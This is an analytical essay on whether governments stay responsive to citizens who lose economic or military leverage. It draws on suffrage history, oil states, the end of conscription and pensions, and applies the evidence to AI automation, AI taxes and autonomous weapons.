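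Aidt and Jensen followed European countries from 1820 to 1938. One more revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75% higher odds of a reform. They estimate that nearer revolutions had larger effects, with one 500 km away raising the share by about 2.4 points and one 1,000 km away by about 1.5.

Liberal ideas might have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. To check this, Aidt and Jensen used a list of more than 350 influential liberals, such as John Stuart Mill and Victor Hugo, and counted how many each country had at the time. The number had no clear effect on the extension of the vote, and the link between revolutions abroad and reform remained. But such a count is a crude measure of ideas, and the link became less certain when they accounted for whatever affected all of Europe in a given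 year.

Strikes reflect workers' economic leverage more directly than revolutions do. In 2007, Kim linked strikes to the extension of the vote in 12 western European countries from 1880. Aidt and Jensen report that this link does not hold after accounting for lasting differences between countries or for changes common to all of them. This is only weak evidence against the idea that economic leverage helped workers win the vote, because workers in a very strong position seldom need to strike.

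The fear explanation has a similar problem, because many frightening protests achieved nothing. Britain's Chartists, a mass movement of the 1830s and 1840s, demanded the vote for all men and did not get it. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt and co-authors, acknowledges the objection that most countries had large demonstrations that led to no obvious reform. Unless researchers can say beforehand which protests should frighten an elite, they risk calling a protest a threat only because reform followed it.

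### Workers, peasants and landlords

Fear of a large and angry population does not seem to be enough to bring democracy, since peasants have won it less often than industrial workers. For *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) collected data on who took part in movements against governments around the world from 1900 to 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers led to democracy more often than other movements, and this result held when the researchers allowed for other explanations. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. Peasant-led protests rarely led to democratic reforms, according to the researchers' summary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO).

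Peasants could be very dangerous to a government. Peasant armies brought the Communists to power in China in 1949, but no democracy followed. So the danger of revolt cannot be the whole reason workers' movements did better.

Industrial workers' ability to stop production may explain their success, but they also lived nearer the seat of government and had unions that could negotiate for them. Tunisia's unions helped to broker its transition to democracy after the Arab Spring of 2011, as part of a broad coalition that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2015. Their part in the negotiations may have mattered as much as their power to strike. Egypt's movement drew mainly on urban professionals, and its democracy collapsed within a few years. Tunisia's lasted until President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021.

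Adaner Usmani's industry-based measure of disruptive capacity comes closer to economic leverage. In 2018 Usmani used it, along with a measure of landlords' strength, to compare how democracy developed across countries. In *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2019), Usmani concludes that democracy came about because poor people could disrupt the lives of the rich. But disruption is broader than leverage, since unemployed people can disrupt by blocking a road even if nobody needs their work. Industries that gave workers a strong position also brought them together in large numbers, so a measure based on employment will partly reflect how easily they could revolt.

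Landlords often needed workers badly and opposed giving them the vote. *Landowners and Democracy* discusses what many scholars consider the most robust finding on the subject, that democracy suffers where powerful landlords depend on farm labour. These landlords kept labour cheap by controlling access to land, and workers with votes could have changed the law. Employers' need for workers was a reason to keep workers out of politics, much as it had been a reason to bind peasants to the land.

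### Elites who gained from a wider vote

Elites may also have extended the vote without needing or fearing the people who received it. Lizzeri and Persico argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that a small electorate encourages politicians to buy support with personal favours, while a large one makes them compete by offering things that benefit everyone.

As an invented example, suppose 100 rich men can vote and the government has 100 to spend. The money could build a sewer worth 1.5 to every resident, but a candidate could win by instead promising 51 voters favours worth almost 2 each. The rich would then get only 1 each on average, so most of them would be better off with the sewer unless they were sure of getting favours. If 300 more people could vote, a candidate would need 201 supporters and could offer each only about 0.5 in favours. The sewer would now win more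 votes, so a majority of the rich could favour extending the vote even if the poor posed no threat.

Lizzeri and Persico find this consistent with how public spending and party competition changed in nineteenth-century Britain. It would explain why some elites supported reform before any riot. The Whigs, for example, had favoured limited reform before the Swing riots, partly because they expected the new voters to support them.

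The theory explains the timing of reforms less well, because a revolution in a neighbouring country does not suddenly increase the benefits of public goods such as sewers. Aidt and Jensen controlled for urbanization, a rough measure of demand for these goods, and still found that revolutions abroad were associated with reform.

Elites' interests may explain what a reform contains better than when it happens. In 1867 Britain's Conservatives, who had opposed a Liberal reform bill the year before, passed a more radical one under Benjamin Disraeli. The hope of winning over new voters doesn't explain this well, because the act expanded the electorate by 145% in the towns and only 45% in the counties, where the Conservatives were strongest, and they lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson think the party saw reform as unavoidable after riots in London's Hyde Park and preferred to write the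 terms itself. The act limited how many seats moved from the counties to the towns.

### Why states built schools

Mass schooling is a second way to test the roles of need and fear. The economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav argued in *Das Human-Kapital* (2006) that industrialists supported public schools because their machines were more profitable with educated workers. They supported this by examining how members of parliament voted on England's 1902 education act. Their argument depends on industrialists' need for educated workers but not on the workers' leverage, because industrialists would gain from schools even if workers could not threaten to withhold anything.

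Acemoglu and Robinson instead treat schooling as a result of the vote. Britain committed to universal primary education in 1870, three years after many urban working men gained the vote. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900.

In most countries, state-controlled primary schooling came before democracy, typically by about a century, according to Paglayan's (2021) *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education*. Using data on 109 countries over 200 years, Paglayan found that democratization had little or no average effect on primary enrolment. Democratization could expand schooling where most people had lacked it, and low enrolment in 1870 suggests that Britain was such a case. But in three-quarters of the countries that democratized, a majority already had access.

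Rulers therefore had reasons other than poor people's votes to build schools. Paglayan lists industrialization among the possible motives, along with promoting loyalty, building a nation and redistribution. *Education or Indoctrination?* (Paglayan 2022) emphasizes the motive of keeping order. After outbreaks of mass violence, rulers worried about the moral character of the population and doubted that force or concessions alone would keep the peace. Schools that taught children to obey could prevent future rebellions. Sultan Said of Oman also feared revolt, but he thought schooling would cause it.

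*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, cites Paglayan's 2022 article to support the view that universal education was a necessary response to states' dependence on their citizens. The article is poor support for this, because the rulers it describes built schools to control people who might rebel. A state does depend on its people's obedience in a loose sense, but that is different from needing their work or taxes. Paglayan's findings are more relevant to the paper's separate claim that the threat of uprisings acts as a check on governments.

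These schools also show that pressure from below does not necessarily make a government more responsive. The state built them to make children obedient. Children could learn to read there, but their parents may have wanted land or lower taxes instead.

### Separating need from fear

A strike that stops the railways costs their owners money and can also leave a city short of food and its people angry. If the government then extends the vote, the strike alone does not show whether it acted because of lost output or because it feared disorder.

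The state of the economy can help show whether fear of revolt or need for workers led to reform. In Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions*, people are most likely to threaten revolution when they have least to lose, for example in a recession. Strikes usually do most damage when business is good and replacements are scarce. A reform made in a slump therefore suggests fear, while one made in a boom suggests need. Britain in 1867 and Sweden in 1918 were both in economic difficulty, which supports the fear explanation. Across Europe, however, Aidt and Jensen found no clear link between the business cycle and the extension of the vote, though output figures from the period may be too poor to reveal one.

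The order in which British workers gained their rights is more informative. Many urban working men won the vote in 1867, eight years before Parliament abolished the criminal penalties for quitting before a contract ended. Workers already had some leverage in 1867 because they could refuse to sign a new contract, but the law limited it. They gained much of their freedom to use that leverage only after they had the vote.

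## Whether responsiveness survives a loss of leverage

Most of the evidence so far concerns people who were gaining leverage, whereas the worry about AI is that people who already have votes, courts and pensions will lose leverage. Few groups in a democracy have lost nearly all their leverage, but many have lost some. British workers, for example, kept the vote when their unions weakened in the late twentieth century.

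### Oil in existing democracies

Norway is the usual evidence for the persistence version. Drago and Laine count it as a rentier state, but its government funds most of its spending with taxes on the non-oil economy. It saves its oil income in a fund, worth about NOK 20,500 billion (roughly $2 trillion) at the start of 2026, and aims over time to spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, 3% a year. Figures in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026* imply that these taxes cover about 72% of that year's spending outside the oil sector, and the fund about 21%. A one-off change in tax collection raises the 2026 tax share, but taxes covered about 69% in 2025.

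Norway therefore shows that an established democracy can choose to keep depending on its taxpayers, but it is poor evidence of how a government behaves once it no longer depends on them.

That need is slowly declining, and the saving rule does not prevent this, because the same percentage of a larger fund pays for more. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reports that the government plans to spend NOK 608.4 billion of oil money in 2027, which is only 2.7% of the fund. Statistics Norway's *High and declining surplus* reports that taxes other than oil taxes fell from an average of 44.3% of output outside the oil sector in 2000–2009 to just over 40% in 2025. The OECD's Hansjörg Blöchliger describes a debate about whether Norway needs a further rule to limit spending, but that debate concerns the risk that the fund will lose value, not citizens' influence.

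If the proportional version is right, Norwegian policy should have become slightly less responsive as oil money grew. In the online appendix to *Affluence and influence in a social democracy*, Mathisen (2022) applied Gilens's method to proposals that divided rich and poor, and compared 1966–1984 with 1985–2014. The coefficient linking adoption to poor people's support was −0.03 in the first period and 0.23 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. For the affluent, it rose from 0.60 to 1.27. With only 83 proposals in one period and 94 in the other, neither change is statistically clear. Enns's criticisms of the method also apply here. There is no sign of a general decline in responsiveness, but this comparison could easily miss a small one.

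Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, followed 131 countries from 1962 to 2009. They treated a rise in the world price of a country's main export commodity as a windfall, since few countries can influence that price. Windfalls had no significant effect on democracies and little on deeply entrenched autocracies, but they made unstable autocracies more autocratic. Caselli and Tesei also found no significant average effect on democracies among the 65 countries that relied most on their main commodity. This check matters because some democracies in the full sample hardly depend on theirs, such as the United States, whose main commodity is maize.

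Caselli and Tesei explain this apparent persistence with a threshold. In their model, rulers can spend resource income on staying in power, for example by buying votes or repressing opponents, but they do so only if office is valuable enough. In an invented example, spending 10 raises a ruler's chance of staying in office by ten percentage points, so the ruler gains only if office is worth more than 100. In a second country, officials and citizens resist, so the same spending adds only four points, and office must be worth more than 250. A boom that raised the value of office from 50 to 90 would change nothing in either country. A boom that raised it to 150 would end fair elections only in the first.

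Caselli and Tesei suggest that Norway may resemble the second country. But they cannot measure any country's threshold, and they infer that a democracy is below its threshold from the fact that it is a democracy. Their results for democracies therefore fit persistence and a distant threshold equally well.

In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) compared each of 12 countries, after its oil discoveries had peaked, with a composite of similar countries that had no such peak. Most became less democratic than their composites in the long run. Only India and Colombia had been highly democratic beforehand, and neither showed a statistically significant decline.

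These two cases support persistence less than they seem to. Twenty-five years after the peak, Colombia scored 7 on a scale from −10 to +10, while its composite scored about 9.3. Spain made up 88% of the composite and, unlike Colombia, was not fighting a long guerrilla war. India imports most of its oil, and Colombia's government has relied mainly on taxes, so both states still needed their taxpayers.

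Venezuela came closer to that point. It held competitive elections for forty years after 1958 while oil usually supplied more than half of government revenue, which fits persistence well. But living standards fell after the oil price dropped in the 1980s. Voters lost faith in the main parties and elected Hugo Chávez in 1998. Chávez and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, then dismantled the democracy, helped at first by a new oil boom. A defender of the threshold version could say that the state had always needed its taxpayers too little. But a long economic crisis might have had the same result in a country without oil.

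### After conscription

Governments have also come to need fewer soldiers. *Explaining the worldwide decline in the length of mandatory military service, 1970–2010* finds that compulsory service has declined considerably since 1970. If people won rights through military service, the end of conscription shows whether those rights depended on governments continuing to need soldiers.

In the United States, campaigners argued that men old enough to be drafted at 18 were old enough to vote, and a constitutional amendment lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971. The draft ended two years later, but the voting age has stayed at 18. This is a clear case of responsiveness surviving a loss of leverage, although those in power gave up very little by letting 18-year-olds keep the vote.

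High taxes on the rich did not last as well. Without conscription, their supporters have to rely less on the wartime argument for compensation and more on the argument that the rich can better afford to pay. *Why might governments tax the rich*, by Scheve and Stasavage, traces this second argument back to at least the sixteenth century. In a passage from their book quoted by Econlib (2016), they predict that the conditions behind the wartime argument are unlikely to return soon.

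The top US income tax rate fell from 70% when the draft ended to 50% in 1982 and 28% in 1988, and is now 37%. But Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and still had a top rate of 83% on earnings in the late 1970s, which it cut to 40% by 1988. Germany suspended conscription in 2011, and its top rate was still 45% a decade later. If the loss of leverage lowered these rates, it did so after very different delays. Inflation, competition for mobile wealth and new economic ideas explain the timing of the cuts better.

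According to a ScienceNordic article on the research behind the 2018 book *Warfare and Welfare*, war raised countries' social spending, but the effect had disappeared about 25 years after the war ended. By then spending was growing for other reasons. Programmes that began partly because of war therefore outlasted its influence. This fits the idea that responsiveness survives a loss of leverage, though new supporters such as pensioners may have sustained the programmes.

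The end of conscription also removed only one kind of leverage. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, in *Martial origins of democracy*, describe conscription as a tax paid in kind. A government that ends conscription has to hire volunteers at market wages, and it needs taxpayers to fund those wages.

### Weaker unions and a smaller labour share

Across the rich countries of the OECD, the share of employees in unions fell from about 30% in 1985 to about 16% in the late 2010s. The labour share also fell in most of these countries after 1980. So workers lost some leverage over employers, and probably over governments, while keeping the right to vote.

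Governments responded in different ways. The average top rate of income tax in the OECD fell from about 66% in 1981 to about 43% in the 2010s. Public social spending rose over roughly the same period, from about 15% of national output to about 21%. Much of that increase went to pensions and health care for ageing populations, so it does not show that governments became more generous to workers. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden passed reforms in the 1990s and 2000s that made their taxes and benefits less redistributive, but no rich democracy took the vote away from workers.

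Changes in whose opinions governments followed are better evidence of lost influence. Before 1998, left-leaning governments in the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden followed the views of low- and middle-income people on economic and welfare policy about as closely as those of the affluent. In data from 1998 onwards, left-leaning governments favoured the affluent about as much as right-leaning governments did. Only the later data include Germany, which may explain some of the change.

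This is some of the better evidence for the proportional version, since left-wing parties had depended on unions for members, money and votes. But the parties were also courting middle-class voters and adopting more market-friendly ideas. Governments sometimes weakened unions, as Margaret Thatcher's did in Britain in the 1980s, so workers lost leverage partly because government had become less responsive to them.

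Britain's coal miners lost almost all their leverage. Their strikes in 1972 and 1974 caused power shortages across the country, and the second led to an election that the government lost. After defeating a year-long strike in 1985, Thatcher's government closed many of the pits, and the last deep mine shut in 2015. Miners had wanted above all to keep the pits open, and the government no longer had to give way on this. But the miners kept their votes, health care and state pensions, and many moved onto disability benefits.

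In 2024, when former miners could no longer strike, a new Labour government gave up £1.5 billion that it could have claimed from their pension scheme. This raised their pensions by about a third. Labour had promised the change in its manifesto while trying to win back seats in old mining areas, so its pursuit of votes explains the decision better than the miners' leverage as workers does.

Other people's leverage may have protected the miners, because a government that needs most of its people gains little by excluding one small group from services that everyone uses. If each group had its own threshold, we would expect miners to have lost far more than their jobs.

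### Why governments pay pensioners

Retired people are the largest group that governments support without needing their work. Norway's National Insurance Scheme takes about a third of the national budget, and the Norwegian Government's *The National Budget 2026* lists retirement pensions as the scheme's largest single increase. The future pensions Norwegians have already earned would cost about NOK 11,500 billion, more than half the value of the oil fund.

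The US federal government spends several times as much on each older person as on each child. States and towns pay for most schooling, which narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Current or future usefulness cannot explain the gap, since children will one day work and pay tax. Family ties don't explain it either, since most adults care at least as much about their children as about their parents.

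Votes are a better explanation. Children can't vote, and in US presidential elections about three-quarters of citizens over 65 do, compared with roughly half of those under 25. France offers a rare comparison between votes and strikes. In 2023, months of strikes failed to stop the government from raising the pension age from 62 to 64. Parliament suspended the increase in late 2025, when a government without a majority needed the Socialists' support to survive. But in 1995, strikes forced an earlier government to drop a pension reform.

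But pensions also exist where votes count for little. In 2018 the Russian government planned to raise the pension age for women from 55 to 63, but settled on 60 after protests and a sharp fall in President Vladimir Putin's popularity. In China, retired employees of urban firms receive on average more than ten times as much a month as retired farmers. Past contributions explain much of this gap, although urban workers have also been better placed to protest where officials would notice. Votes and family ties don't explain it, because neither group can vote the government out and farmers have children too.

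Past contributions seem to matter because they make people feel entitled to a pension, much as Ugandans in experiments demanded more when they thought the money was theirs. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted workers to pay into Social Security, the US state pension, so that "no damn politician" could scrap it. Contributions give weaker protection in law than in politics. In 1960 the US Supreme Court ruled that workers have no property right to future payments. After 2010, when Greece could no longer borrow and its creditors demanded savings, it repeatedly cut pensions that people were already receiving.

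Pensioners fit the persistence version better than any other group here, since they earned a claim while they worked and kept it afterwards. Their votes and past contributions probably reinforce each other. But today's workers, who pay for most state pensions, have their own reasons to support them. They expect to retire, and without the pensions many would have to support their parents. Pensioners may therefore be relying on the leverage of people who still work.

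### What these cases cannot show

In all these cases, the state still needed most of its citizens for something. Norway needed taxpayers, countries without conscription needed workers, and workers outside unions still produced most of what their governments taxed. Even Venezuela needed people to run its oil industry. When much of the industry's staff went on strike against Chávez in 2002, he dismissed about 18,000 of them, but he had to find others to do the work.

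The vote and large welfare programmes survived considerable losses of leverage, which is evidence against the claim that responsiveness is proportional to leverage. Changes in top tax rates and in whose opinions left-wing parties followed fit the claim better, though both have other plausible causes. We can't tell from these cases whether responsiveness persists as leverage falls or fails below some threshold, because no rich democracy has yet come close to a fiscal dependence as low as, say, 20%.

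### Who enforces an election result

The persistence version relies heavily on the vote, since people who keep it can use it to defend everything else. One objection is that a vote protects people only if someone can punish a ruler who ignores it. In March 1920, soldiers seized Berlin and replaced Germany's elected government, installing Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Millions of workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days. On this view, voters whose work nobody needed could not have saved that government.

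Southern states drove most Black voters out of elections after 1877, although the Constitution still guaranteed their right to vote. In 1903 the Supreme Court refused to order Alabama to register Black voters, reasoning that if white Alabamians were determined to keep Black people from voting, "a name on a piece of paper will not defeat them". This history supports the claim that voting rights need enforcement, but not that economic need provides it, because Southern landowners helped to take away the votes of Black workers they depended on heavily.

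The main reply is that courts, officials and shared norms also enforce elections. After the 2020 US election, Donald Trump asked Georgia's chief election official, a fellow Republican, to find enough votes to reverse the state's result. The official refused, and courts across the country rejected dozens of lawsuits contesting the election. In Guyana the same year, the Caribbean Court of Justice upheld a recount that the governing party had lost, and foreign governments pressed the president to leave. Neither result depended on a general strike or a tax revolt. Losing politicians also have a reason to accept defeat if they expect to win a later election.

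But judges cannot enforce their own rulings, so the reply works only if other people obey them. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, he sent soldiers to parliament. Many hesitated to use force, and lawmakers got inside and voted within hours to end martial law. Kapp met similar resistance in 1920, when civil servants ignored his orders and the central bank refused him money. A ruler who wants to overturn an election needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, and their refusal can protect voters who have no economic leverage.

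## How far the historical evidence applies to AI

Oil revenue lets a ruler pay soldiers and officials, but even the richest oil ruler depends on them, and they might refuse an order. AI could do some of their work, along with much of what ordinary workers do. If the leverage argument is right, this makes AI more dangerous than oil. But AI differs from oil in who owns it and how governments earn money from it. Some writers on AI also overstate how bad the oil states are.

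### What the oil states warn of

*Position*, the paper on token taxes, wrongly claims that most Saudis and Omanis live in abject poverty. By 2010 Oman's child mortality was less than a third of the Middle East average, according to figures that Drago and Laine quote in *The Intelligence Curse*. The claim fits Venezuela better, but most Venezuelans became poor as their oil industry collapsed in the 2010s, so Venezuela is a weak example of a government too rich to need its people.

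Drago and Laine's main example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, where about 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite the country's minerals being worth over $24 trillion. Those minerals are still in the ground, so they cannot have freed the government from needing taxpayers, and decades of war are a more obvious cause of the poverty. By Drago and Laine's figures, Congo gets about a third of its state revenue from mining and Norway gets about 30% from oil. The two governments rely on resources to a similar degree, yet living conditions in Congo are among the worst in the world and those in Norway are among the best.

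A different danger is that people could live comfortably under an autocracy but have no way to object if it later cut their benefits. Moritz von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, suggests that elites who no longer needed workers or soldiers might still provide basic services, as Gulf rulers do. Such autocracies could be the most stable, because they would have popular support.

### Where AI differs from oil

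Gulf governments own their oil and receive most of the profit directly. Private companies own most advanced AI, so a government can fund itself from AI only by taxing those companies. Corporate taxes supplied just 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. The oil comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because private ownership means no ruler could keep the money as Sultan Said did in Oman.

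The historical comparison also understates the risk, because AI companies could gain the leverage that taxpayers lose. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a worst case in which income tax revenue falls just as more people need welfare. The government would have to make a deal with AI companies to fund itself, which would give them considerable power over public spending. The companies could also threaten to cut off AI systems that other firms and countries relied on, which Carvalho compares to a strike.

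Oil and AI also differ in how easily their owners can avoid tax. Norway can tax oil companies' profits at 78% partly because the companies cannot take the oilfields elsewhere. Data centres are hard to move once built, but a company can copy an AI model to another country in hours. It can also assign the rights to the AI model to a subsidiary in a tax haven, which then charges the company's other branches for using it. In Bates and Lien's model of taxation, owners who can avoid tax like this get a better bargain from the state.

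Boix (2021) argues in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* that mobile wealth is good for democracy, because owners who can escape high taxes have less reason to fear voters. Von Knebel expects AI wealth to be less mobile, and so worries more that its owners will turn against elections. If Boix is right, people may keep the vote partly because they can't use it to tax the wealthy very much.

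Most countries will import AI, and oil is a poor guide to what will happen to them. A country that imports oil still taxes its own workers' wages, but if it imports AI to do their work, the money that paid those wages may go to a foreign company as licence fees. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, models this with Britain as the importer and assumes that the AI owner's profit stays at about an eighth of output. In the model, foreigners gradually come to own about 70% of Britain's capital. The importing government would have a shrinking tax base and no windfall to live on.

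Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and train workers for them. Drago and Laine point out that AI will not run out, so the comparison with oil understates the risk. Countries became somewhat more democratic when their oil output fell, but no similar decline would weaken a ruler who depended on AI revenue. AI profits could disappear, though, if competition drove down prices. Carvalho thinks this became more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025. Cheap AI would weaken AI companies' power over governments, but it would not make workers any harder to replace.

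Gulf rulers sell their oil abroad and hardly need customers at home, whereas AI companies sell largely to businesses that serve households. This dependence on household spending protects households less than it seems to, because customers have leverage only if they have something of their own to offer, such as work. If the government taxes companies 100 and gives the money to households, who spend it on the companies' products, the companies get their 100 back but have to supply the products, so they would be better off without the arrangement. Drago and Laine add that companies could sell mostly to each other and to the very rich, so the need for customers may only slow households' loss of leverage.

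### Work

The evidence so far does not show that AI has made most workers less needed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering several million Americans up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses, with young workers the exception. From November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others.

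Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing existing staff. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and employment was flat or rising where they use it to assist their own work. This pattern suggests that AI is a cause, but the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. The Dallas Fed, part of the US central bank, found that the most exposed occupations' share of young people's employment fell only from 16.4% to 15.5% between November 2022 and September 2025.

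The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) is more sceptical about AI's effect on employment. Unemployment rose among young people both with and without degrees, though graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This is good evidence that AI is not the main reason for the weak job market, but it could still have reduced hiring in particular occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had employed fewer young workers but had not adjusted their base pay. If AI had already weakened workers' bargaining position generally, pay should be lower too, although it often changes slowly. The young people who missed out on jobs have still lost leverage, because someone who was never hired cannot strike. Their age group is also the least likely to vote.

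Forecasts are a weak guide to what comes next. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that current models differ widely on which occupations and industries are vulnerable. Wages could also rise for years before they fall. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages can keep rising while there are some tasks AI cannot do, but collapse if AI can do every task.

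To see why, suppose that making one unit of a product takes ten tasks, each task takes one worker a day, and 100 workers can switch freely between tasks. Suppose also that machines are cheap and plentiful.

| Tasks machines can do | Daily output | Output lost if the workers walk out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 or more | 0 |

Each newly automated task frees workers for the tasks that remain, so a day's work becomes more valuable. Workers are needed most just before the last task is automated, and they lose their leverage once it is. If there were ten tasks, anyone who measured the workers' leverage after nine had been automated would conclude that automation had increased it.

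The result depends on having enough machines. If there were only enough machines to make 10 units a day, automating nine tasks would leave 100 people competing for ten jobs, and wages would fall well before full automation. Korinek and Suh also find that wages fall before full automation in an economy where automation outpaces investment. Real workers also cannot switch jobs as easily as the workers in this example, so some would lose their leverage while others gained it.

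Some work may stay with people even if machines could do it. Dorrell reports that the economist Daniel Susskind argues we may prefer human artists and teachers, and may feel obliged to keep people involved in medicine and politics. Susskind accepts that such preferences could change as AI improves. If these preferences last, they would protect some workers' incomes better than those workers' leverage. A family that insists on a human tutor can still replace any particular tutor, especially if many other people have lost their jobs.

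Workers can also use their current leverage to delay their replacement. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting after striking for nearly five months in 2023. American dockworkers struck in 2024 and won protection against fully automated equipment, though employers refused a total ban on automation. Unless a law supports such agreements, they are hard to renew once an employer can operate without the workers who signed them.

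### Taxes

Automation could strain public finances long before it makes workers unnecessary. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models this for the European Union, where governments tax wages more heavily than income from capital. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the labour share of the economy's income falls by 4.5 percentage points and the tax rate on wages is 20 points higher than on capital income, the government loses revenue worth 0.9% of that income, even though tax rates haven't changed.

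In the main scenario, AI makes the economy 12% larger, but the deficit still grows by nearly one percentage point of output if public services keep up with what people want. Tax revenue rises, but more slowly than the economy. Governments could expand public services by 7.3% without adding to the deficit, but people would want an expansion of 11.3%. Governments would therefore still need their taxpayers. If foreigners own the new capital, the deficit grows even if governments do not expand services at all.

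Wossnig summarizes several new taxes that American politicians and business figures have proposed. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge for each token that AI companies process. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search engine DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10% surcharge on token bills, with the money reserved for displaced workers. Amodei raised the possibility of a 3% levy on revenue from the use of AI models, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for a tax on the energy that data centres use.

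The writer Dave Friedman objected to Cuban's plan for a fixed charge per token because companies decide how their software divides text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without doing less work. Prices per token have also fallen so fast that a fixed charge would soon be either far too high or too low to matter. Weinberg and *Position* propose charging a percentage of the bill instead, which avoids both problems. But *Position* would exempt AI that businesses buy for their own use, to avoid discouraging investment. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI would then pay no token tax on the AI, although lost payroll taxes are one of the main reasons for the tax.

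Friedman also warned that a tax on American providers would favour foreign ones. Countries that import AI have the opposite problem, because the companies they want to tax are abroad. In Wossnig's model, taxes on corporate profits, robots and tokens largely miss the foreign owner's profit, but a levy on AI revenue earned in the country reaches it, as does a tax on licence fees sent abroad. *Position* proposes that governments collect the token tax where people use AI, which would make it more like the two taxes that reach foreign profit in the model.

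Any of these taxes could help pay for schools and pensions, but none would make the government need the people who use them. According to the leverage argument, a state that funded itself by taxing AI would be less likely to go bankrupt but more like a rentier state. This is no reason to reject such taxes, since a government without money cannot provide services however much it needs its people. But balancing the budget would not resolve the political worry that a government may neglect people it does not need.

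### Broad ownership

Spreading the ownership of AI might do more. Noema's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* (2026) distinguishes taxing AI's owners afterwards from what it calls *universal basic capital*, which gives the public a share of the AI economy from the start. Boix favours a version that gives everyone a fixed sum at birth and lets them spend only the returns as adults. A tax on robots could pay for it. Boix would introduce it only once AI had created a permanently unemployed class.

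By then the unemployed would already have lost their leverage as workers and would have to win their shares with votes alone. Owning capital would not necessarily restore that leverage. A person who can sell shares or move them abroad can withhold something from the government, but Boix's recipients could do neither. Their protection would come mainly from property law, which would be harder to weaken only for them because it also protects wealthy owners.

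Alaska has a weaker form of shared ownership. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. The dividend has still survived because few politicians want to campaign to abolish it. Alaskans own no individual shares in the fund, so they have relied on elections to protect the payment.

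### Force

Most rich countries had stopped relying on mass armies long before modern AI, so automating their forces would not take much leverage from ordinary citizens. It would take more from the soldiers, police and officials whose refusal can stop a coup. In 2024, South Korean soldiers hesitated to carry out their orders at parliament. A ruler with autonomous weapons would need fewer people to obey such orders, and might find it easier to choose loyal ones.

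The United States is investing in such weapons, and the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. The Pentagon's earlier Replicator initiative aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems. These plans show that the military considers the weapons important, but not how many soldiers they will replace. Both sides in Ukraine have used drones on a vast scale and still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Von Knebel also thinks drones are unlikely to replace military personnel entirely in the near term.

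AI may reduce the number of people needed for surveillance sooner than for other work. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) gives the example of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for a population of 16 million, or roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. AI could monitor everyone's messages with far fewer staff, which would leave fewer people who might warn a neighbour or deliberately lose a file. According to research that Carvalho cites, local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and it helped them prevent further unrest.

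The most encouraging finding from the oil states is that rulers built schools and clinics when they feared revolution. That finding may apply less to a government with advanced AI, which Drago and Laine argue could detect almost any threat early and would have less to fear from an armed uprising. They also doubt that concessions won by threats would last once the threat had passed. Oman's services have lasted for half a century, but its rulers never had the means to rule out another revolt.

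Rebels could also use the new weapons. Von Knebel considers the possibility that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available, which would give governments a reason to keep appeasing the public. But wide availability would also arm terrorists. A small group with powerful drones could frighten a government without representing anybody, and the concessions might then go to that group rather than to the public.

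### Whether elections can adapt

Boix's main reply is that democracies can correct themselves. If automation harms enough voters, politicians who want to win elections have a reason to retrain them, share the gains or slow the technology down. Boix calls this *re-equilibration*. It does not depend on anyone needing the voters' work, so it directly challenges the premise that institutions would stop being responsive to people whose work they no longer needed.

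The historical record seems to support Boix. Of 69 collapses of democracy between 1800 and 2007, none happened in a country with an income above $10,000 a head in 1996 dollars. But every rich democracy in that record also needed its workers and taxpayers, so we cannot tell whether wealth or need protected them. Wealth has also not been a complete protection since then. V-Dem later classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy, even though its income was well above the $10,000 level.

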